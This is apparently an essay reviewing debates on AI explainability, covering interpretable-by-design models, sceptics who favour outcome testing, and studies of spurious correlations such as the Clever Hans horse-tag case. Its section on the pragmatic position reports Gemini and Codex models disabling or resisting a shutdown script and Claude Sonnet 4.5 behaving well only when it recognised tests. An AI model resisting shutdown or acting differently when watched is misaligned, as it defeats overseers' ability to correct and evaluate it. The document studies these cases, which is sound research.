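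The right kind of explanation depends on the use. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible reconstruction is enough when a service robot surprises somebody by taking the long way round a building. Investigators and regulators need to know the actual decision process. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, they also need to know what in its training caused the mistake, because that may show where else the system will make it. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell a reconstruction from the real process, which is a good reason to agree in writing beforehand which kind of explanation the system will provide.

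Luckcuck and colleagues show how a system might be designed around such requirements, using the example of a wheeled robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measures radiation and must keep its distance from the storage drums. A logic-based program makes the decisions. It turns sensor readings into statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans that people have written. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. All information passes through, or is copied to, a central unit that stores it for later explanations.

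Suppose the robot heads for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the central unit can look up the sensor reading, the statement drawn from it and the rule against collisions. A safety inspector can also ask why the robot can't go to a place too close to a drum. The program then tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule blocked it. Because the program works by logic, engineers can prove mathematically that its decisions will always respect certain rules.

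The architecture was still a plan when Luckcuck and colleagues described it, so there were no results to judge it by. It also doesn't explain the image-recognition network's errors. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the robot will faithfully explain that it turned to avoid an obstacle, but not why the network misclassified the shadow. They suggest showing the operator the image, which would at least reveal the mistake.

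Aviation has similar needs. In the 2024 issue of its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for developers and investigators from explanations for operators. Developers have to understand a model in depth before it is used in flight, and investigators need recorded data to work out afterwards what it did. A pilot or air traffic controller needs relevant information that is easy to understand and available at the right moment. Luckcuck and colleagues similarly note that in an emergency, a long explanation could use up the time needed to prevent an accident.

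Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want similar practices for large language models. They propose "audit hooks", permanent logs that connect each output to the parts of the model that produced it, and standard tests that certifiers would repeat for each new version. They wrote the paper at a company, Lexsi Labs, and did not test their position. They acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist on the scale required.

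There is better evidence that explanations need checking after a system is changed. Koh and colleagues trained one version of their x-ray model to put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts. This version had the same layout and the same ten concepts as the others, but correcting its concepts made its grades slightly worse. A developer who changed that one setting and didn't repeat the test could give radiologists a correction tool that makes the grades worse.

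### Language models with readable internals

No short list of concepts can cover everything a language model deals with. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists five principles for making these models interpretable by design, including matching their internal parts to human concepts and making their internals sparse.

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small sparse models on Python code by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. To see how a model did a task, they removed as many parts as they could while it still did the task well, leaving what is called a circuit.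 On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The model's circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later in the model, an attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The model could still do a task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit for that task, but did badly when they switched off only the circuit.

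The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence for the explanation than plausibility alone, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour they had not yet observed.

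A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Even in small models, each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

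Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, put concepts into the model instead. They built software that labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Then they trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to pass its information through a concept layer just before the output. The score for each possible next word is a sum:

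score = contributions of all the concepts + remainder

The remainder covers whatever the labelled concepts miss. Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 5, of which 3 comes from the concept "football", 1 from "journalism" and 1 from the remainder. Removing "football" lowers the score to 2, as the explanation implies, because the model computes the score by adding these numbers.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It covers only the last step, not the large network that determines how strongly "football" is present. Leakage can also return. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The explanation would then show the correct contribution under a misleading name, and someone checking the model for discrimination could miss the problem.

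Steerling-8B is also far smaller than the leading models. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters. Guide Labs found that the concept layer caused a small loss of performance that stayed constant as training computation increased by a factor of up to about 1,000. That is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the result holds for the largest models.

### The cost in accuracy

According to Rudin, the common assumption that more interpretable models are less accurate is a myth. Rudin also criticises a well-known chart of this trade-off, from a US military research programme, that was not based on any data. Studies that measured the difference in accuracy have had mixed results.

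| Task | Interpretable model | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest in Florida | Three rules | COMPAS: similar error rates | Rudin |
| Predicting failures in New York's power grid | Simple models | Other algorithms: at most 1% different | Rudin |
| Grading knee x-rays (typical error on a scale from 0 to 3) | 0.418 to 0.435 | Standard network: 0.441 | Koh and colleagues |
| Identifying 200 bird species (share wrong) | 19.9% to 24.3% | Standard network: 17.5% | Koh and colleagues |
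| General language tasks | Steerling-8B | Similar-sized models: average scores within about 10% | Madsen and colleagues |
| Predicting Python code | Weight-sparse models | Ordinary models: same ability for 100 to 1,000 times less computation | Gao and colleagues |

How much performance these models lose seems to depend on how well people can already describe what matters for the task. Age and prior offences are already meaningful inputs. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to decide the grade, so a model that sees only those concepts loses little, and it needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. The 112 bird attributes describe the species less completely, and nobody has a full list of what matters in language. The other models in the Steerling-8B comparison had 2 to 16 times more computation for training, which may account for some of the gap.

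Rudin adds that comparing models on a fixed dataset does not show one benefit of interpretable models. The New York records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. Because Rudin's team could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

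Rudin's weaker policy seems reasonable for high-stakes decisions based on a table of meaningful inputs. It is fair to ask an organisation that wants to use a black box to show what it would gain. Rudin has never come across a high-stakes task that needed one, though this experience comes mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. It is little evidence about language models, where the most readable designs are still far from the most capable.

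Post-hoc methods have found real faults, so the strongest version of the view, that only built-in explanations are worth having, goes too far. Rudin accepts that post-hoc methods can find faults. One of Rudin's examples is a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which showed what kind of machine had taken the image. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

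Gao and colleagues have also begun to use readable models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. In the sparse model, they found the signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they applied this change to the dense model through a bridge, it became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

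## The view that testing and outcome data do the job better

A bank can compare its refusals across groups to check whether it lends fairly, and a hospital can count how many of a system's diagnoses turn out to be wrong, without either knowing how its system works. Sceptics about explainability think such checks usually provide better evidence than an explanation, which may persuade people even when it misdescribes how the system works. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an online essay from 2023, argues that other methods would probably work better for whatever people want to do with interpretability.

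### The comparison with medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine doesn't need explainable AI any more than it needs explainable drugs. His examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and lithium, which they have used to stabilise mood for half a century and whose mechanism is still uncertain. The best evidence for a drug is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or an alternative and compare the results. London thinks hospitals should likewise choose algorithms by how well they perform. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets out this argument and replies to it.

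A convincing explanation can do harm if it takes the place of a trial. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. Insisting on readable models could also harm patients if those models are less accurate. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and a black box detects 95% of the cases while a readable model detects 92%. The readable model would miss 300 more cases.

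Sceptics also respond to the pneumonia example by arguing that hospitals should use a model only for decisions they have tested it on. The pneumonia model predicted deaths under normal care, which is a different task from deciding whom to treat first.

The comparison has a weakness. A drug is the same substance during and after a trial, and researchers try to recruit people like those whom doctors will treat, but models are often used on data unlike their test data. For example, Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did not work reliably on long ones. The researchers found this by testing, so the example doesn't prove that anyone needed an explanation. But as with the horse photos, a good score was only a guide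 to performance on similar inputs.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks opacity is a problem in medicine when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or for clinicians and machines to decide well together. Buijsman adds that a drug does not make decisions. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but they can say why they chose it, perhaps because it helped similar patients. A doctor could defend a model's advice by its track record in the same way, but that record describes the average case. Software can flag an unusual patient, but it can't show whether the model handled that patient sensibly. Buijsman thinks an explanation might, but acknowledges that whether explanations help people spot more mistakes is partly a question for experiments.

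Also, accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the system. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and they count this as a reason to value interpretability.

### Measuring the goal directly

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or knowing when to trust a result. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they confuse one possible solution with the problem and may overlook better solutions. Someone worried about discrimination can compare outcomes between groups and look for bias in the training data, as auditors of health-care algorithms do.

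Krishnan also doubts that an account of a network's workings would give people what they are asking for. According to Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares such an account to someone explaining their answer by describing how their neurons are firing. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fair procedures, trust and the ability to contest decisions than access to the algorithm's inner workings.

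Explanations seem necessary, for example, when a doctor and a model disagree, or when the doctor wants to know how much weight to give the model's agreement. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two based their diagnoses on different signs. Krishnan thinks people can find out which signs a model uses by examining its training data and testing it, without following its calculations. Buijsman replies that this isn't enough when the doctor and the model use the same signs but reach different conclusions, because the doctor then needs to know which of them weighed the signs better.

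Some of this dispute is about what counts as interpretation. Covering the website tag on a horse photo tests which features a classifier uses, so Krishnan could count it as an alternative to interpretation. But it also produces a saliency map, a standard form of explanation. Krishnan accepts that interpretability may be one useful tool among many against discrimination, and says the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

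Direct measurement also has limits of its own. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incomplete goals applies here too, because people can only measure a fault they have thought of. To measure unequal treatment, they also need a record of who belongs to which group. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Total |
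|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 70 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Women | 70 | 50 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Total | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

A lender's approval rates can be the same for men and women, and for younger and older applicants, even if it approves 70% of older men and only 50% of older women. An auditor who compared applicants by age and sex together would see this gap. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and many of those groups would be too small for a reliable comparison. If the lender had not recorded applicants' ages, the auditor could not find the gap in its outcome data.

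An explanation might show that the model lowers the score for long gaps in employment, which could prompt someone to ask who tends to have such gaps. They would still need outcome data to find out how many people the penalty had affected and by how much.

### Who benefits from explanations

Even explanations that work may not reach the people a system affects. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI, based on interviews with about 30 people. Most used it internally to help their engineers. The organisations said it was hard to give explanations to users because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good ones in real time. But the biggest obstacle was that the organisations were not clear about what the explanations were for. In another 2020 study, 20 design practitioners at IBM said the available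 techniques largely failed to meet users' expectations.

Understanding a system also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. When England cancelled exams in 2020, students received grades from a simple algorithm that favoured rich schools because it took account of each school's past results. Students who learned how it worked were outraged. Newman concludes that explanations need to come with testing, independent audits and legal accountability.

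This is a serious criticism of organisations that promise the public transparency but use explanations only in-house. It is a weaker criticism of using explanations to find faults, since the engineers in the first study used explanations mainly as basic checks on their models and to find spurious correlations. People affected by a model can benefit from the resulting repairs without seeing an explanation, but they have to rely on the engineers to look for the faults that matter to them and to fix what they find. In England, knowing how the algorithm worked at least gave the students a specific objection to make in their protests.

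### Models too complex for a short account

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise attempts to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and the connections between them. They compare large networks to the weather. Meteorologists study larger patterns rather than following every molecule in the atmosphere, because the behaviour of the whole depends on weak interactions among a huge number of parts.

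The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. An explanation that someone can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if a paragraph could capture what such a model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

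They believe the field's record supports this. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different collection of text, it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to handle one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse, so they were probably only a partial explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on this research "roughly nonexistent".

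People often have narrow questions about a large model that a partial explanation can help answer, even if the model's size is a good argument against expecting an account that is both complete and short. A partial explanation can rule out a hypothesis. If covering the website tag doesn't change a classifier's answer, the classifier did not need the tag to recognise that horse, no matter how many parameters it has. A partial explanation can also help with rare cases. Gao and colleagues worked out from a circuit that their model would close too few brackets after a very long list.

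If removing the tag doesn't change the classifier's answer, researchers can't conclude that it never uses the tag. It might use either the tag or the horse's outline, whichever is available, and still depend on the tag in photos where the outline is unclear. Networks can also compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the part normally does nothing.

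The philosopher Scott Robbins has a different objection, that people can use an explanation only if they know which reasons are acceptable. He thinks they could then write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a reason without being able to write down the full rule. For example, nearly everyone can tell that a website tag is a bad reason to call something a horse, even though nobody has managed to write a program that lists everything that makes an animal a horse.

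Hendrycks and Hiscott favour looking inside models by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and using those patterns to make models more honest or harder to misuse. They mainly object to building up an explanation from the smallest parts.

### Weak foundations

In July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues used their surveys of researchers' and practitioners' methods to argue that explainability research has developed in the wrong order. Of the papers they classified, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the classifying, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

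Practitioners had similar problems. When asked how they chose a method, 52.9% mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% mentioned popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. And 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Deep learning succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it, but its researchers could see their models becoming more accurate. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, say explainability research has no comparable sign of progress. They want researchers to state who will use an explanation and for what, to make claims that an experiment could refute, and to test explanations on the people and tasks they are meant for. They don't ask researchers to stop working on new methods, and they mostly exempt research that studies the insides of models to understand them scientifically.

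Most practitioners in the survey were nevertheless satisfied. Of those who responded, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. This is weak evidence that the explanations worked, partly because people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Their critique supports the sceptics' doubts about what explanations have achieved, but the solution they propose is better research on explanation.

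### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, now agrees with part of the sceptics' case. Supporters of interpretability often argue that a deceptive AI system could fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda used to accept this argument, but says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than internal methods, which also have deep problems. Without a major breakthrough, Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

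An internal method can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it catches systems that the test misses. Suppose each misses 20% of deceptive systems. If their errors are independent, using both reduces the share missed to 4%, but if they miss the same systems, it stays at 20%.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to work out everything a network does. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. It now thinks it learned little from that measure, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, the researchers had expected classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better than other probes,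 but the classifiers mostly did not. The autoencoders were good, however, at revealing things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

The team now recommends choosing a task that tests progress towards a real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought showed signs that it was confused by having to finish the problems and also let itself be shut down. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had found a possible explanation in the chain of thought and tested it with the new prompt, so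 they didn't need to examine the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that researchers at Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Behavioural tests were also not enough to assess Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern linked to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

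More tests of the same kind could not have revealed this, because the model's behaviour depended on whether it recognised that it was being tested. The intervention might also have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the pattern carried other information related to misalignment. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but says researchers should check for it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction, even though the field had invested heavily in them.

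Methods like these don't belong clearly to either side of the debate. The Gemini probes for cyberattacks don't either, because they use a model's internal activity to raise an alarm but don't explain why it gave a particular answer. They need far less computation than a second language model that reads every prompt, since Gemini computes the activity anyway. Nanda's team is willing to use internal methods and explanation separately, choosing whichever works better for the task. It accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce larger breakthroughs, but thinks too few researchers currently take the pragmatic approach.

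### Where the three views disagree

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate, such as whether explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected. Supporters of explanation expect that they do, and supporters of built-in explanation expect this mainly from systems designed to give faithful reasons. Sceptics expect that careful testers would have found most of the same faults. Cases in which investigators already knew what to look for provide little evidence either way.

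Another question is whether explanations add anything to behavioural tests. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same model and amount of time, and let only one group use explanations. The other group would need good tests, and access to the training data if investigators would normally have it. Otherwise, explanations might seem useful only because the alternative was poor.

The three views also differ on whether explanations improve people's decisions. A faithful explanation could still lead a doctor to accept more of a model's mistakes, or a loan officer to defend a bad refusal more confidently. Experiments can measure this by showing clinicians a model's predictions with and without explanations and comparing their decisions.

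## Finding spurious correlations

Developers would gain most from explanations that reveal faults nobody had thought to test for. The best-known example is a real version of the horse classifier described earlier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures small patches of a photo, summarises the measurements for each of eight areas and feeds the summaries to a linear model.

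The network and the Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on horses, with average precision scores of 81.6 and 80.5. Average precision reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every photo with a horse above every photo without one. These scores did not reveal that one of the two classifiers had a serious fault.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

To find out which parts of a photo each classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the classifier's output, such as its score for "horse", and divides that number among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each one contributed. Each neuron's share is then divided in the same way among the neurons that fed into it, and so on back to the pixels. The share of neuron i, called its relevance, is

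Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the next layer, zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and Σₖ zₖⱼ is the total that neuron j received. The outer sum runs over all neurons that i feeds into.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6, and two neurons contributed 4 and 2 to it. The first neuron got three quarters of its input from pixel A and a quarter from pixel B. The second got half from pixel B and half from pixel C.

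| Pixel | Share from first neuron | Share from second neuron | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ × 4 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | ¼ × 4 = 1 | ½ × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | ½ × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The relevances of the pixels add up to the output, and colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap. Many other saliency methods instead measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

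A heatmap can have the correct total without being faithful, because there are many ways to divide 6 among three pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues used several versions of the rule for different kinds of layer, and each version divides the score differently. They therefore had to run experiments on the classifiers to check what the heatmaps suggested.

### The source tag

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but for some photos the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the photo's source. The researchers looked through the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photos. No one had noticed the tags for almost a decade, and they appeared in the test photos too.

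Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photo. The network's output hardly changed, but the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, which showed that it needed the tag in that photo. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse, which showed that the tag could produce this answer without any horse in the picture. The heatmap had indicated where to look, but it could not establish either of these things.

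The Fisher vector classifier had similar trouble with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water at the bottom of the photo. It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed this partly to the classifier's design, which measures each area of the photo separately and so makes it easy to learn to link a pattern in one place with a label. The network had the advantage of training first on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Heatmaps also helped reveal that a pinball-playing program was ignoring the flippers, although that fault came from its objective rather than a pattern in its data.

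### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

A tag on a fifth of the horse photos is fairly easy to find. Someone who inspects ten random photos has an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once. If only 1% of the photos had the tag, the chance would be about 10%. Raising it to 95% would take around 300 photos, and few people would study that many heatmaps for every class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated this work with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

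1. Compute a heatmap for every photo of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and use these links to sort the heatmaps into groups.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are. The links can be converted into a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the heatmaps fall into four almost separate groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.
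5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies on horse photos. It detected a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photo, a tag on a wide photo, or hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photo by copying its edge pixels outwards. Aeroplane photos often have plain sky at the top and bottom, so the padding produced smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

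They confirmed it by altering the photos in other ways. The network's score for "aeroplane" fell when they put random noise at the edges, mirrored the photo or cropped it to a square. When they added sky-blue bands to photos without aeroplanes, the score rose. That rise is hard to explain unless the network was using the bands, whereas noise might have lowered the score just by making the photos look strange. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the fault was limited.

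This is good evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected faults. A tester could have found the problem by changing the padding, but nobody had a reason to try.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked at what they could have learned from performance alone. Comparing the two classifiers' scores by class highlighted birds, dogs and sheep, where the network did much better, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles to recognise horses, though both classifiers did better on horse photos with hurdles, which might suggest that both relied on them. The network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump, and to the riders' knees.

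### Chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems failed when tested in new hospitals. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that the team also used generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image.

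DeGrave and colleagues blamed how researchers had collected the training data, a method they described as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. For example, if most images of infected patients come from one source and most other images come from another, anything that distinguishes the sources will also predict the diagnosis. Researchers had collected data the same way for CT scans and for other diseases.

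*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that models can take shortcuts based on cues as mundane as the patient's position or text printed on the image. It calls these shortcuts a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, and says that adding data does not necessarily help.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a system in a new hospital, the obvious alternative to explanation, cannot ensure that the system relies on signs of disease. The same shortcut may work in the new hospital. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a system that recognises the position will do well in both but fail at a third that positions patients differently.

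*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any diagnostic model. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the rest better than chance, a diagnostic model could use that property too. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

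Developers can run this check before they train anything, which is an advantage over heatmaps. However, a detective finds only the kind of shortcut it was built for, and it can't show whether a particular diagnostic model uses that shortcut.

### A recent case

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show how large the gap between apparent and real performance can be. They trained a network to detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose slides differ slightly in colour. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network got 99.0% right on validation images with the same imbalance. On test images with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it got 55.3% right overall and only 9.2% right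 in the worst of the four groups.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy would separate the images by hospital colour. It instead picked out a few images with a black bar across part of the tissue. All of them happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar predicted the diagnosis in this sample. On celebrity portraits, where the researchers had made hair colour correlate with gender, SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour.

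Nobody had planned either pattern, so this is new evidence that SpRAy can find patterns its users were not looking for. But Delzer and Bender did not test whether removing the bars or changing the backgrounds would change the networks' outputs, so the patterns are only suspected faults. In the same two cases, SpRAy failed to separate the images by the much stronger correlation that the researchers had built in.

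### Testing explanations on planted faults

Successful discoveries don't show how often explanations miss a fault, so researchers need models with known faults to study that. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such models to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. They gave the training images of a single class either a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, which are easy to see, or a blurred background, which is harder to notice.

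To check that the models had learned the faults, they then added the signal to images that a model had not assigned to the marked class. They counted a model as faulty if it now assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%, whatever the signal and class.

Adebayo and colleagues tried three types of explanation. The first was feature attribution, for which they used four methods, not including layer-wise relevance propagation. The second was a concept-based method like the one described earlier for zebras and stripes. The third ranked the training images by how much they influenced the way the model handled a given test image.

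For the attribution methods, they compared heatmaps using a score of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and above 0.75 highly similar. These are the ranges across the four methods for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the signal | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
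| Faulty and sound models' heatmaps, on images with the signal | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Faulty and sound models' heatmaps, on images without the signal | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |

The heatmaps showed the tag when the image contained one and the model relied on it, but they mostly failed to show the blur. They also raised false alarms, because a sound model that ignored the tag still produced heatmaps for tagged images that scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal heatmap. Removing the tag and rerunning the model would expose such a false alarm.

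The last row of the table represents a developer who doesn't know about the signal and sees only images without it. High similarity there means the explanation gives no warning. One method, Guided Backprop, scored 0.75 for the tag, but the other three scored below 0.4, so their heatmaps differed between faulty and sound models. Adebayo and colleagues still say the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown signal. That seems right in practice, since a developer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare with and would not know that anything was unusual.

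The concept-based method raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. Scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not reveal a problem. The rankings of training images were useful only if the chosen test image happened to contain the signal.

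### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
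|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Still, even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the typical rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound one. Influential training images made people equally doubtful about both models.

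These results are compatible with the discovery of the source tag. The tag was visible and appeared in many of the photos that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. They were experts in the method and had a second classifier whose heatmaps looked quite different. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, which might have found the tag or the stripes by grouping heatmaps from many images. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a few heatmaps from one model, but weaker evidence against systematic searches.

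### Information that people cannot see

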